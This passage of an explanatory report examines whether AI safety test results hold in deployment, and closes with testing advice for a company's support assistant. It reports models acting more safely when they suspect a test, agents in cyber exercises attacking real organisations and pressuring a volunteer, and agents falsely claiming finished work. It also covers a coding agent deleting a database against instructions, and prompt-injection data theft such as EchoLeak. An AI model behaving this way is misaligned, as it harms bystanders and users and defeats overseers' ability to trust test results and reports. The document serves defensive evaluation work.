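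Depending on the model and benchmark, 12.6% to 51.8% of runs mentioned a test. Holding 5,000 neurons this way cut that share to at most 1.4%. With the neurons held, QwQ-32B, an open-weight reasoning model from 2025, also refused harmful requests less often.

Feng and colleagues checked whether the missing words had caused this by looking only at requests where the model never mentioned a test, with or without the intervention. Holding 30,000 neurons still lowered refusals from 56.5% to 46.4%, while holding the same number of randomly chosen neurons lowered them only to 54.5%.

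They then repeated the intervention while preserving the part of the neurons' output that pushes the model towards refusing. By comparing the two versions, they could divide up the fall in refusals:

| Route | Share of the fall in refusals |
|---|---|
| The model no longer writes that it is in a test | 4–10% |
| The neurons no longer push directly towards refusal | 48–57% |
| Unstated awareness and other internal changes | 39–47% |

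The first share is small enough that it could be zero. The last is an upper limit for unstated awareness, because it includes any other effects of the intervention. About half of the fall therefore came from neurons that carry both recognition and refusal, and anyone who ignored this overlap in a steering experiment would have attributed the whole fall to awareness. In a lighter intervention on a different benchmark, holding only 1,000 neurons fixed sharply reduced mentions of testing but hardly changed refusals, which supports the same reading.

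In *Models That Know How Evaluations Are Designed Score Safer* (2026), researchers trained three families of models on about 106 million tokens of text describing what evaluations typically look like. The models then scored safer on safety benchmarks. According to *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, they did so without ever saying that they were in a test. Later models might also score safer by accident, because developers train them on web text that includes a great deal about benchmarks.

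Recognising a test can make a model look more or less safe, depending partly on what it thinks the test is for. *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* (2026) sorted the reasoning of Qwen3 32B by whether the model thought someone was testing its limits or its ability to follow instructions. The model complied with the benchmark's requests 24 to 46 percentage points more often when it thought the test was about following instructions. Such a model might behave less safely in a test than in use if it mistook a safety question for a test of skill.

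*The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* (2025) gives examples of test awareness both reducing and increasing harmful compliance. In one, a model refused a harmful task when it suspected a test, then carried it out after steering removed the suspicion. In another, the model refused at first but complied when steering increased its awareness of being tested.

Many models may hardly change their behaviour when they think they are being observed. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites a 2025 study of 25 models that measured a "compliance gap", the difference between how often a model complies with requests when it thinks its answers are being observed and when it thinks they aren't. The gap exceeded 1% in only five models.

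A deployer therefore can't correct a safety score for evaluation awareness by subtracting a standard amount. This matters most for scores like Claude Mythos 5.2's in Anthropic's weakened sandbox, where the model improved on its predecessor but also voiced more suspicion that it was being tested. To learn how much of that improvement would persist in real use, Anthropic would have to remove the suspicion without weakening the model's restraint. Feng and colleagues managed that only partly, in a much less capable model.

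## What do reported incidents show about untested conditions?

In several tests in 2026, Claude models treated the real internet as part of the exercise and attacked real organisations. Anthropic began looking for such cases in July, after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of an isolated test and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a search through 141,006 test runs. In six of them, a model had gained unauthorised access to real systems, belonging to three organisations in total.

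All six runs were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a fictional company's machine and find a hidden piece of text. The prompt told the model it had no internet access but set no limits on where it could look. Because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that built the exercises, the machines had a live internet connection, which gave the models a permission nobody had intended.

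### How three models responded

Claude Opus 4.7 couldn't find the text on its intended target, a fictional company, and in four runs it turned to a real company with nearly the same name. It gained access to a database with several hundred rows of live data. It recognised in every run that the company was real but continued.

Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public library, and 15 outside systems installed it before the library took it down. Early in the run, the model wrote that this would be a real attack if the internet was real, but it then dismissed that possibility. An internal research model lost contact with its target, tested at length whether the internet was real, and wrongly concluded that it was a replica. The model broke into one company's system and stopped when it realised the company was real.

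The July report presented this last case as somewhat reassuring, because the newest of the three models had stopped unprompted. A longer investigation that Anthropic published in September removes most of that reassurance. The investigators restarted models from chosen points in the recorded runs, sometimes after editing a line, and counted how often the models repeated their behaviour. When restarted from the point where it had recognised the real company, the research model backed off within ten steps in only 5.5% of re-runs. It might have stopped later in the others, but its good behaviour in the original run was probably luck.

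| Model | What it took the target for | Effect of edits in the re-runs |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | A real company taking part in the exercise | Further evidence that the company was real made no difference. A notice forbidding access cut activity against it from 69% to 23% of re-runs, and an explicit ban from the operator cut it to zero. |
| Mythos 5 | Part of a simulated internet | Hints that the internet was real made no clear difference. A plain statement that it was real stopped the original attack every time, but in 22% of re-runs the model looked for a simulated way to do the same thing. |
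| Internal research model | Part of a replica of the internet | A statement inserted into its own reasoning that the target was real made it back off every time. |

Opus 4.7 and Mythos 5 would have needed different warnings. Opus had already identified its target as real, so its warning needed to state that it had no authority to attack. Timing also mattered. A reminder of the exercise's limits stopped Mythos 5 in 90% of re-runs when it came immediately before the model's next step, but in only 40% when it came three steps earlier. A refund limit in a support assistant's system prompt may be hundreds of steps back, but the situations differ because the assistant usually won't be in the middle of an attack when the limit applies.

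### Misconfiguration or model failure?

The first of Anthropic's two reports attributes the incidents mainly to the faulty setup, since the models had reason to think everything they could reach was simulated. The second, however, concludes that the models were also reckless and interpreted the evidence in a biased way.

The best evidence for the second view comes from Mythos 5. When Anthropic showed separate copies of the model each tool result from the incident in isolation, the copies classified 79% of the results as coming from real systems. During the incident, the model's reasoning clearly treated new evidence as real in about 1% of its actions. The model could evidently identify real systems from the tool results, but mostly didn't while it was carrying out an attack.

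Closing the internet connection would have prevented all of this, whichever model was running, but the choice of model also mattered. Anthropic put nine models at the point where Mythos 5 had committed to the attack and ran each for one step. Mythos 5 held back in about 23% of re-runs, while Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5 always did. But Opus 5 almost never held back at the corresponding point in the research model's run. The models were continuing another model's work for only one step, so the percentages are a poor guide to what they would do from the start. They do show that a model's ranking can change from one incident to the next.

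A fourth incident, from January, came to light in August. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its target unreachable and tried to end the exercise, but another fault in the set-up stopped the command from working. The model tried seven more times during the run, but it also looked elsewhere and broke into an outside organisation's systems. A working exit command might well have prevented this. In every re-run where Anthropic gave the internal research model explicit permission to abandon an impossible task, the model did so within four steps of losing its target.

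Anthropic acknowledges that its pre-release tests gave no warning of misbehaviour this severe. The tests had never included a hacking exercise that gave mixed signs about whether it was simulated or real and that could not be solved within the permitted area.

Anthropic compared two candidate versions of Mythos 5, one trained partly on exercises in respecting limits and one trained without them. The version without them scored slightly worse on alignment tests, but the difference was within the usual variation between training runs, and employees found that version much more usable, so Anthropic released it. Anthropic now considers leaving out the exercises a mistake, which suggests that a difference in safety scores can matter even when it is small enough to be due to chance.

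### An internet connection left on deliberately

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had its own incident in late July. It was comparing two simulated networks by having seven models try to break into them. The agents had internet access so they could download tools, and AISI had switched off the developers' filters against cyberattacks to measure the models' full capabilities.

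According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet in 10 of the 122 runs. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used false identities to pressure a volunteer to approve it. The volunteer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm. The agents stayed inside their sandbox and used a connection that AISI had given them for one purpose to do something nobody had thought to forbid. A support company takes a similar risk when it gives its assistant an email tool for answering customers, because the assistant may be able to use it to email anyone.

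In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe the task had no legitimate solution. That can't fully explain why agents overstepped, because they also did so in runs where they had everything they needed.

The results by model are easy to overread:

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% |
| Five other models together | 44 | 0 | 0% |

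The five other models averaged fewer than nine runs each. Even nine independent runs without a failure are compatible with a failure rate of up to 28%, so the absence of failures is weak evidence about any one of these models.

The runs weren't independent either. One agent left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, along with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them. One bad run could have made others worse, so the 21% may reflect a single chain of events as much as a stable tendency of Mythos 5.

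### The developers' reply

OpenAI and Anthropic both answer that customers don't get the models in this form. OpenAI (2026) explains that some tests deliberately lower the safeguards to measure underlying capability, not ordinary behaviour in public products. AISI says much the same about its own set-up. Anthropic thinks the behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody is telling Claude to carry out a cyberattack.

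This is a good reason not to read 10 runs in 122 as a forecast for customers, and Anthropic has some evidence for it. It ran the filters from its products over the records of its first three incidents. The filters against cyberattacks would have stopped all three sessions almost at once, because the instructions openly described an attack. When Anthropic applied the filters to the models' actions alone, they still flagged more than 40% of steps in each run.

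Another safeguard, Claude Code's automatic check on actions, would have blocked 66% of Mythos 5's actions and 55% of Opus 4.7's, but only 7% of the research model's. A monitor that reviews runs afterwards would probably have missed the Mythos 5 incident. It flagged about 50% of the model's actions when it couldn't read the model's reasoning, but only about 1% when it could, because it too then treated the run as simulated.

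The reply is weaker for tasks unrelated to hacking. There is no obvious reason a filter against cyberattacks would trigger when a support assistant issues a refund it shouldn't. Anthropic also built simulated tasks in ordinary software and data engineering that an agent could complete only by probing or crossing the boundary of its sandbox. Mythos 5 tried to cross it in 59% of runs, Opus 5 in 15% and Mythos 5.1 in none. Anthropic's own figures show a higher rate for Sonnet 4.6, at 70%, although the company describes Mythos 5 as the worst model on this test. Sonnet 4.6 was also the safest of the five models that Wei and colleagues exposed to planted instructions on OpenClaw, so resisting outsiders seems rather different from respecting limits.

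Developers who reply that a bad result doesn't carry over because the test differed from the product also need to explain why a good result from the same test would. The two cases differ somewhat, because a model that behaves well with its filters off will presumably do no worse on the same task with them on. But filters are only one of the differences between such a test and a deployment.

Researchers also disagree about how much the incidents reveal about the models. In Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute says that "you ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks", and that talk of rogue AI hides the human decisions behind it. Her explanation accounts well for the break-ins, but less well for the deception of a volunteer who had no part in the exercise.

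Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the research organisation Apollo Research, notes that similar behaviour has appeared at several developers, which suggests that it is hard to train away. However, some of these cases share a cause. CyberScoop's *AISI, OpenAI report more ‘unsanctioned’ model hacks* describes an incident on 29 July in which OpenAI models attacked a real website during a test that Irregular ran, and Irregular's exercises also led to all four of Anthropic's incidents. The Hugging Face attack supports Hobbhahn's view better because those models bypassed controls meant to keep them off the internet, as OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains.

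### Agents and products outside these tests

In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) set up six OpenClaw agents that had no hacking exercise to complete. Two ran on Claude Opus 4.6 and four on Kimi K2.5. Each had its own virtual machine, was connected to email and a chat server, and could run any command and edit any file in its workspace, including its own instructions. For two weeks, twenty AI researchers gave the agents ordinary requests and tried to make them fail.

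Agents obeyed people who weren't their owners, disclosed private information and got caught in loops that wasted resources. In several cases, an agent reported finishing a task when the state of the system showed it hadn't. One agent was trying to protect a secret in an email but had no tool for deleting messages, so it disabled its whole email client without properly checking that the secret was gone. A missing permission can evidently cause trouble too, if the agent has a much broader one it can use instead.

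This setup is closer to a real deployment than a sealed exercise, but few companies would give an agent so much freedom or have twenty experts try to mislead it. The agents also needed a lot of human help, and their scheduled tasks often failed to run. Shapira and colleagues describe eleven cases, chosen as representative examples, and also report attempts that failed, such as a request for help with forging emails. The cases therefore can't be used to calculate a failure rate.

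Two incidents in 2025 involved commercial products with their normal safeguards, so the developers' reply doesn't apply to them. In July, the software entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was building an application with the coding agent of Replit, a programming platform. He had told the agent to make no further changes without permission, but it deleted his live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives. It then wrongly told him that he couldn't restore the data. The evidence is mainly Lemkin's own posts, but Replit's chief executive confirmed the deletion and promised to separate development databases from live ones. Lemkin had given his instruction only in the conversation, and the agent still had write access to the database.

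The other case, EchoLeak, was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can search a company's email and documents. Researchers at Aim Security showed that an outsider could send an employee an email with planted instructions. If Copilot later retrieved that email while answering the employee's question, it could put private data into a web address, which the employee's software would then contact without the employee clicking anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw in June 2025 and said that no customers had been affected. Part of the flaw was an ordinary software fault in how the application handled the model's answer, which a test of the model alone would have missed.

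In each of these cases, somebody could have prevented the harm either by changing the model's behaviour or by changing something else:

| Case | Change in the model's behaviour | Change outside the model |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's incidents | Stop at signs that a target is real or off limits | Close the internet connection |
| AISI's incident | Leave bystanders alone | Allow downloads only from approved sites |
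| Disabled email client | Ask the owner before disabling anything | Supply a tool for deleting messages |
| Replit | Obey the ban on changes | Remove write access to the live database |
| EchoLeak | Ignore instructions in retrieved emails | Stop the software from contacting outside addresses by itself |

Asking whether the model or the configuration was to blame is therefore often the wrong question. A safety score covers at most the middle column, and only for situations like those tested.

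### From a case to a rate

One well-documented case proves that a failure can happen under the documented conditions. This refutes any claim that the system never fails that way, but it doesn't show how often the failure happens in normal use.

The apparent failure rate depends on which records are counted. Anthropic reported six bad runs in 141,006, or about one in 23,500. After finding the fourth incident, it widened its search to roughly 481 million records of many kinds, including training runs and the logs of helper agents, and found no further cases as severe. Seven bad runs in 481 million is about one in 69 million. The apparent rate fell by a factor of nearly 3,000, even though the count rose from six to seven, because most of the added records came from situations where this kind of failure was unlikely or impossible.

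Anthropic also deliberately simulated the dangerous situation. In an exercise that could not be solved within the permitted area, Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of runs. The software running the exercise actively tried to provoke bad behaviour, so a fixed test would probably give a lower figure.

The failure rate in normal use also depends on how often such situations arise, which Anthropic says it doesn't know. Suppose, for illustration, that the 82% applied to the support assistant. If one in 1,000 of the company's 50,000 monthly conversations put the assistant in a comparable position, the company would see 41 serious failures a month. If one in a million did, it would see about one failure every two years.

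A lack of reported incidents is weak evidence too, because incidents are reported only if somebody notices them. The two organisations that Anthropic had reached by July hadn't detected the intrusions, and Anthropic's own first search missed the fourth incident. If reviewers catch only one failure in five, 1,000 runs with no known failure provide about as much evidence as 200 runs with perfect detection, which raises the 95% upper limit on the failure rate from 0.3% to 1.5%.

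Case reports are more useful as a source of new tests. Wei and colleagues used the cases from *Agents of Chaos* to guide the people who collected data for their benchmark, which measured how often attacks succeed. Anthropic has added the impossible exercise to its pre-release tests, and its newer models do better on it. Opus 5 took severely harmful actions in 31% of runs and Mythos 5.1 in 33%. In every one of those runs, the model had said, correctly this time, that its surroundings were simulated. The test therefore can't show whether the same models would have stopped on the real internet.

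## How can a deployer find and test what the developer did not?

Suppose the household-goods company has chosen Claude Opus 5 for its support assistant. It plans to run the model through the API in a vendor's support software, with read-write access to the mailbox and payment service and read-only access to the customer database. The assistant could then refund up to £50 without human approval. Before switching it on, the company needs to know which of Anthropic's results apply to this plan and what it has to test for itself.

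### Reading a system card

A system card is the report on a model's tests that a developer publishes at release. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 is nearly 200 pages, but only about ten of them cover the misuse of agents and attacks on them. For each result in those pages, the deployer should record the tools, scaffold, safeguards and attacker used in the test. The table does this for the four prompt-injection tests, using the results with extended thinking.

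| Where the model ran | Attacker | Success without added safeguards | Success with added safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 scenarios from Gray Swan, covering coding, computer use and other tools | Stored attacks that had worked on several models, up to 15 attempts | 2.0% chance within 15 attempts | Not reported |
| 40 coding scenarios | A program that refines its attacks, 200 attempts per scenario | 0.56% of attempts, 13 of 40 scenarios | 0.18% of attempts, 4 of 40 scenarios |
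| 14 scenarios using a computer's screen | The same program, 200 attempts per scenario | 0.54% of attempts, 1 of 14 scenarios | 0.25% of attempts, 1 of 14 scenarios |
| 129 browser scenarios in Claude Cowork, an Anthropic product | Professional attackers' texts, 10 attempts per scenario | 3.70% of attempts, 11 of 129 scenarios | No successes |

The Gray Swan test is probably the closest to the support assistant's situation, because its attackers tried to steal private data and trigger unintended payments. But it used a fixed set of attacks, and none of the four tests used the company's tools, scaffold or refund policy.

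In the coding scenarios, one attack attempt in 180 succeeded, but in about a third of the scenarios at least one of the 200 attempts worked. The second figure matters more to a company whose support address is public, since a stranger can send it 200 emails. If every attempt had an independent 0.56% chance of success, at least one would have worked in about two-thirds of the scenarios, so some scenarios must be much easier to attack than others.

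Results for one kind of tool can also be a poor guide for a company deploying the model with another. Without added safeguards, Claude Mythos 5 resisted attacks slightly better than Opus 5 in coding, where 0.45% of attempts against it succeeded, but far worse in the browser, where 29.7% did.

The last column applies only to a deployer with the same safeguards. The coding and screen tests used probes, which check tool results for planted instructions before the model acts on them. The browser test used "auto mode", which adds a filter on dangerous tool calls. Anthropic describes both as features of its products, so a company that builds on the API should ask whether it gets either. Even with auto mode, where no attack succeeded in 129 scenarios, the share of similar scenarios that an attacker could break could still be as high as 2.3% (the 95% upper limit).

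The word "safeguards" also needs care because its meaning seems to change within the card. In the introduction, where Anthropic says its tests include safeguards unless it states otherwise, the word seems to include the model's own safety training. In the pages on agents, it means separate filters, which several of the tests leave out.

The card also shows that Opus 5 can respond less safely without Anthropic's system prompt. When single messages suggested an eating disorder, it answered safely 99.67% of the time on claude.ai but 96.89% on the API without a system prompt, so unsafe answers were about nine times as common. A shop that sells bathroom scales could well receive such messages. Anthropic encourages companies that build on the API to adopt instructions similar to those in its system prompt.

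Other developers' cards cover different topics. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has sections on prompt injection, obeying restrictions and what the model tells users when its search tool is broken. It also forecasts misbehaviour by simulating deployment, but the simulation uses internal traffic from the coding agent Codex, which has little in common with refund requests. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) includes a change log, which suggests the card may be revised, so a deployer should save the version it relied on.

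Independent results help deployers choose a model. According to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often*, Gray Swan now publishes its own tracker of 17 risk indicators. The chance that at least one of 15 planted instructions would work ranged from 2.3% for Gemini 4 Argon to 94.3% for Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. A gap that large would probably remain under a different scaffold, but the 0.2-point gap between Argon and Gemini 4 Carbon (2.5%) might not.

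### What the law and standards require

If the company builds on a general-purpose model and sells to customers in the EU, Article 53 of the EU's AI Act requires the model's developer to give it enough documentation to understand the model's capabilities and limitations. The minimum contents, listed in Annex XII, include the model's intended tasks, its acceptable uses and how it can interact with outside software, but not safety test results. Developers of the most capable models must describe their evaluations and results in separate documentation for regulators, but the Act doesn't entitle the company to see it.

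For high-risk uses, the Act also requires the system's instructions to state the accuracy and robustness found in testing, and any known circumstances that could change them. Under Article 26, deployers must follow those instructions, assign oversight to competent people, monitor the system and keep its logs for at least six months.

An assistant that answers customers and pays small refunds is probably not high-risk, but the company could make it high-risk without changing the model. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes judging people's creditworthiness and allocating work based on individual behaviour. An assistant that decided who may pay in instalments would probably qualify, as would one that used the staff calendar to give the most punctual workers the best shifts. Under Article 25, a company that changes a system's purpose in this way takes on the duties of a high-risk provider.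 The article also requires a written agreement between the company and its suppliers on the information and technical access the company needs, with an exception for most free, open-source tools.

These high-risk duties are not yet in force. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amending law postponed them to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as credit and employment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already fall under EU safety law.

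NIST's AI Risk Management Framework (2023), a voluntary American standard, comes closer to what the company needs. NIST asks organisations to document the limits on generalising beyond the conditions in which they developed a system (Measure 2.5) and to measure performance in conditions similar to those of deployment (Measure 2.3). But the framework sets no number of tests and no acceptable failure rate, so one vague sentence about limitations might satisfy Measure 2.5. The company will have to write a more useful account itself.

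### Listing the differences

The company can compare Anthropic's tests with its own deployment plan and note which safety claim each difference puts in doubt.

| Part | In Anthropic's tests | In the company's plan | Claim that may not carry over |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | None, or one written for an Anthropic product | A few lines on tone and refunds | Careful answers to customers in distress |
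| Scaffold | Anthropic's products and test software | The vendor's support software | Every result for agents |
| Safeguards | Probes or auto mode in some tests | Whatever the API and the vendor supply | No successful attacks in 129 browser scenarios |
| Tools | Coding, screen, browser and other test tools | Twelve integrations | Resistance to planted instructions |
| Permissions | Simulated actions | Real refunds, paid at once | None, since no result covers the company's refund rules |
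| Number of agents | Usually one | Possibly several, if the vendor's software divides the work | Accurate reports to users |

The last row comes from a check in which Anthropic had Mythos 5 compare a draft of the card's alignment section with the company's internal discussions. The comparison showed that the draft left out how Opus 5 behaves when it directs other agents, although early measurements suggested that it can pass on their claims to users without verifying them. Anthropic plans to cover such settings, but until it does, a deployer should ask its vendor how many agents handle each request.

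Carmakers have a more formal way of handling parts that somebody else tested. The supplier of a microcontroller often doesn't know which car the part will end up in. Under ISO 26262, the industry's functional safety standard, the supplier can develop it as a "safety element out of context" by making assumptions about the car, for example that a separate chip will monitor the power supply and shut the system down if the voltage leaves a certain range. The supplier lists these assumptions in a safety manual, and its safety argument holds only if they are true. The carmaker must check each one against the actual design. If an assumption is false, somebody has to change the car or the component, or show that the difference is harmless.

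Developers of language models publish nothing quite like this manual, but the company can make one by rewriting each difference on its list as an assumption behind a test result. For example, "attackers succeeded in 0.18% of attempts" becomes "attackers succeeded in 0.18% of attempts, assuming that a probe inspects every tool result". The company can test this assumption by planting a harmless instruction in a delivery note and checking that the probe flags it. If there is no probe, the result without safeguards is the one that applies.

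The comparison with cars is limited because a supplier can specify almost everything that passes between a microcontroller and a car, but nobody can list every email that customers might send. Even if the company verified every assumption on its list, it would still need to test the whole assistant.

The company needs a more detailed inventory of its tools. *MCP Pitfall Lab* (Hao and Tan, 2026) proposes one for Model Context Protocol servers, modelled on the parts lists that software companies keep for security reviews. It records each tool's description and inputs, and marks the inputs that an attacker would most like to control, such as a recipient or a web address. It also records whether the tool reads protected data or performs sensitive actions, whether the server checks requests before acting on them, and whether it keeps adequate logs. For the support assistant, such an inventory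 would flag an email tool that accepts any recipient.

Hao and Tan tested four models in email, document and cryptocurrency tasks, and attacks succeeded in 31.9% of 2,579 runs. Their inventory could detect four of six common design mistakes without running the agent, with an F1 of 0.73. It couldn't reliably detect the other two, in which an agent forwards data from one tool to another or text in an image steers a tool call. Finding those required records of actual runs. Fixing the tools reduced warnings from 27 to 16, but fewer warnings don't necessarily mean attacks will fail.

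### Choosing which combinations to test

The company will probably change some of its twelve switches over the next year, and it can't test all 531,441 combinations. Software testers often settle for a covering array, a set of configurations that includes every pair of settings at least once. With only four integrations there are 81 combinations, and nine are enough:

| | Mailbox | Customer database | Payment service | Staff calendar |
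|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Read-write | Read-write | Read-write | Read-write |
| 2 | Read-write | Read-only | Read-only | Off |
| 3 | Read-write | Off | Off | Read-only |
| 4 | Read-only | Read-write | Read-only | Read-only |
| 5 | Read-only | Read-only | Off | Read-write |
| 6 | Read-only | Off | Read-write | Off |
| 7 | Off | Read-write | Off | Off |
| 8 | Off | Read-only | Read-write | Read-only |
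| 9 | Off | Off | Read-only | Read-write |

In any two columns, each of the nine possible pairs of settings appears exactly once.

Twelve integrations form 66 pairs, each with nine possible pairs of settings, or 594 in all, but covering them takes only six more configurations than the nine in the table. A deployer can divide the integrations into four groups of three and assign each group a column of the table, so that all three members share its setting. The nine rows then cover every pair of settings for integrations in different groups, and every case where two members of the same group have the same setting. The six additional configurations cover the cases where two members of the same group have different settings. Each gives the first, second and third members of every group three different settings, using a different one of the six possible orders. The total of 15 is also the smallest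 size for twelve three-way switches in the mathematician Charles Colbourn's published tables. Ordinary testing software may produce a few more configurations.

Suppose the company runs each of the 15 configurations 200 times and sees no failures. If the runs are independent, the zero-failure bound gives an upper limit of about 1.5% on each configuration's failure rate. This limit holds for all 15 at once, because if any of them failed more often than that, there would be less than a 5% chance of seeing no failures in the whole set of tests. For an equal mix of the 15, the 3,000 clean runs give a limit of about 0.1%. The two limits are consistent, since one configuration failing 1.5% of the time would produce an average failure rate of only 0.1% if the other 14 never failed.

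The 0.1% is easy to misuse because no company divides its traffic equally between the 15 configurations, and some of them make little sense, such as a payment service with the order system switched off. Reusing the same 200 scenarios in every configuration also makes the 3,000 runs less independent. Using new scenarios for each configuration avoids that problem but makes it harder to tell whether the configuration or the scenario caused a failure.

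The case for testing settings in pairs comes from ordinary software. Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo, in *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing* (2004), studied failure records from medical devices, a web browser, a web server and a NASA database, and found that one or two settings were enough to trigger 70 to 97% of the failures. Nobody has shown that agents behave the same way. An ordinary bug tends to appear every time its conditions are met, whereas a model may fail only occasionally. Testing a pair of settings 200 times will almost certainly reveal a failure that occurs in 5% of runs, but has more than a one-in-three chance of missing one that occurs in 0.5%.

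A pairwise array also leaves out many groups of three settings. Twelve integrations have 5,940 such groups, and 15 configurations can contain at most 3,300 of them. This gap is serious when testing for data theft, because each theft path combines a source, a store and a channel. The company's own plan is an example, because the table has no row with the mailbox on read-write, the customer database on read-only and the payment service on read-write.

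Arrays that cover every triple need at least 27 configurations for twelve integrations, and in practice a few dozen. Adding the important combinations by hand is usually better. The configuration with everything on read-write contains all 24 theft paths, so the company can try an attack on each path there. It also needs to test other configurations, because some failures depend on a missing permission. For example, an agent with no tool for deleting a message disabled its whole email client.

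The company should do most of its runs on the configuration it intends to use. With 3,000 clean runs there, the upper limit for the real assistant would be 0.1% instead of 1.5%, at least for situations like those in the test. The full array is more useful to the vendor, because its customers will set the switches in many different ways.

### Testing in a copy of the real environment

The company should run these tests in staging, a copy of its systems in which nothing reaches real customers. Baek and colleagues built most of their tools this way for the data-leak tests in Singapore and South Korea. The agent sent email and queried databases through standard interfaces, but the servers were local copies with invented records. The researchers left irrelevant files and old records among the data, so the agent had to decide what to read. They couldn't easily copy the messaging service Slack,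 so they connected the agent to a real workspace, where anyone present would have seen its messages.

A company that makes such an exception needs to know exactly where it is. Anthropic's models attacked real organisations because people believed the test machines had no internet connection. Someone should try to reach an outside address from inside the copy before the first run and after any change to the network.

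Most of the test cases can come from the company's own records. It has never let an AI assistant issue refunds, but its staff have handled thousands of requests. It can give the assistant those customers' emails, have it propose refunds, and compare them with what staff paid. Someone has to read each case where the two differ, because the employee may have been wrong.

The records contain personal data, which the company should replace with realistic made-up details rather than labels such as "Customer 1". In a small test by Wei and colleagues, an agent leaked far more when the workspace identified coworkers by name than when it identified them by job title.

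Testing longer tasks requires a simulated customer. Baek and colleagues used another language model for this, gave it background on the scenario and told it to reply briefly, so the agent had to ask for missing details as it would with a real person. In some runs, the simulated user started acting as the agent. The company should also make tools time out or return partial data in tests, since agents can drop safeguards or invent answers when that happens.

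Marking works better with narrow questions. Baek and colleagues wrote 5 to 15 yes-or-no criteria for each task, and preferred facts to judgements. "No API keys were disclosed in any email" is easier to mark consistently than "no sensitive information was disclosed". The support company could ask whether the refund was at most £50, whether it went to the customer who placed the order, and whether the reply mentioned an internal risk flag. The answers should come from the record of tool calls, because Hao and Tan warn that an agent's account can omit or misdescribe the tools it used.

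The company also needs to count the safety criteria that never applied, because an assistant that gets stuck can look careful. On the six Korean tasks, 2.5% of model C's safety criteria never applied in the Singapore environment, compared with 19.1% in the Korean one.

Testing against attackers needs a separate approach, because a fixed list of attacks soon loses its value. *GPT-Red* (2026) reports that OpenAI's latest models score too well on the commonly used robustness tests for the results to be informative. OpenAI therefore trained an attacking model by self-play to find new weaknesses.

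Few deployers can train an attacking model, but they know their own systems, which outside attackers usually don't. The company could give a few technically minded people the tool inventory and the list of 24 paths, and let them spend a day or two planting instructions in emails and delivery notes, revising the ones that fail. They should also attack the exceptions in the company's defences. VentureBeat describes a demonstration by the security firm PromptArmor against Claude Cowork, whose sandbox allowed connections to Anthropic's API. The planted instructions made Claude send private data through that approved address. The attack worked against both Claude Haiku and Claude Opus 4.5, so choosing the stronger model would not have prevented it.

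These attacks are good at finding vulnerabilities but can't establish that attacks rarely succeed. If ten people attack the assistant independently and none succeeds, the upper 95% confidence limit on the share of similar attackers who would succeed is still 26%.

As a last step, the assistant can run alongside the staff on live messages. It reads real records, but the software logs its refunds and emails instead of carrying them out, and an employee does the work. This test catches problems with real data that a copy might miss, but it is less informative about long tasks, because after the first withheld action the assistant and the real system are no longer in the same state.

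### When to test again

A test result applies to the configuration that produced it, so the company should decide in advance which changes require new tests.

| Change | Tests to repeat |
|---|---|
| New model version or weight format | All of them, including attacks |
| New system prompt, scaffold or memory design | All ordinary scenarios and a sample of attacks |
| New or altered safeguards | Attacks, harmful requests and a sample of ordinary scenarios |
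| New integration | Every path it adds and a sample of old scenarios |
| Read-only to read-write | Every path through that system, and scenarios in which the right action is to do nothing |
| New tool description from a supplier | Scenarios that use the tool, after someone has read the new text |
| Messages in a new language, or much longer conversations | New scenarios of that kind |
| A serious error in use | A scenario that reproduces it, and several variations |
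| No known change | A fixed sample every week |

New model versions will create most of the work. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 on 24 July 2026 and its successor 60 days later, so a company that adopted each version at that pace would have to repeat all of this work about six times a year. It can't assume that an upgrade is safer in every respect. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that the model did at least as well as Opus 5 on every prompt-injection test. But when tested as an agent without production safeguards, it refused malicious requests less often than any other model in the comparison.

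Deployers can easily overlook changes to safeguards because these can happen outside their own software. Help Net Security reports that Fable 5.2, whose filters pass blocked requests to an older model, had about 55% fewer blocks than Fable 5.1 in early testing on Anthropic's own products. Upgrading therefore changes both the main model and how often the older model answers. Anthropic also found that Opus 5 with its fallback, Opus 4.8, was slightly less aligned on some measures than Opus 5 alone. It still considers the combination safer overall because Opus 4.8 is less capable.

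Some changes happen without notice. The Model Context Protocol lets a server change its list of tools, so the company's software should store the approved tool descriptions and refuse to load different ones until somebody has checked them. If a developer offers model names that each refer to one fixed version, the company should use them.

The weekly sample is meant to catch changes that these precautions miss. Suppose it has 300 runs and has never contained a failure. If the failure rate rose to 1%, the next sample would have a 95% chance of containing at least one. A rise from 1% to 2% is much harder to detect. To have an 80% chance of noticing it, the company would need about 1,800 runs before the change and as many after it.

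### What a small company can afford

Computing may cost less than labour. Suppose a run costs 20p, writing a scenario takes 20 minutes, and checking a run by hand takes 10 minutes. If the company writes 200 scenarios, does 3,000 runs in total, and checks one run in 20 by hand, it pays £600 for the model and needs about 92 hours of work. At £25 an hour, the total is about £2,900. Building the staging copy and paying attackers would cost extra, but later rounds would be cheaper because the company can reuse most of the scenarios.

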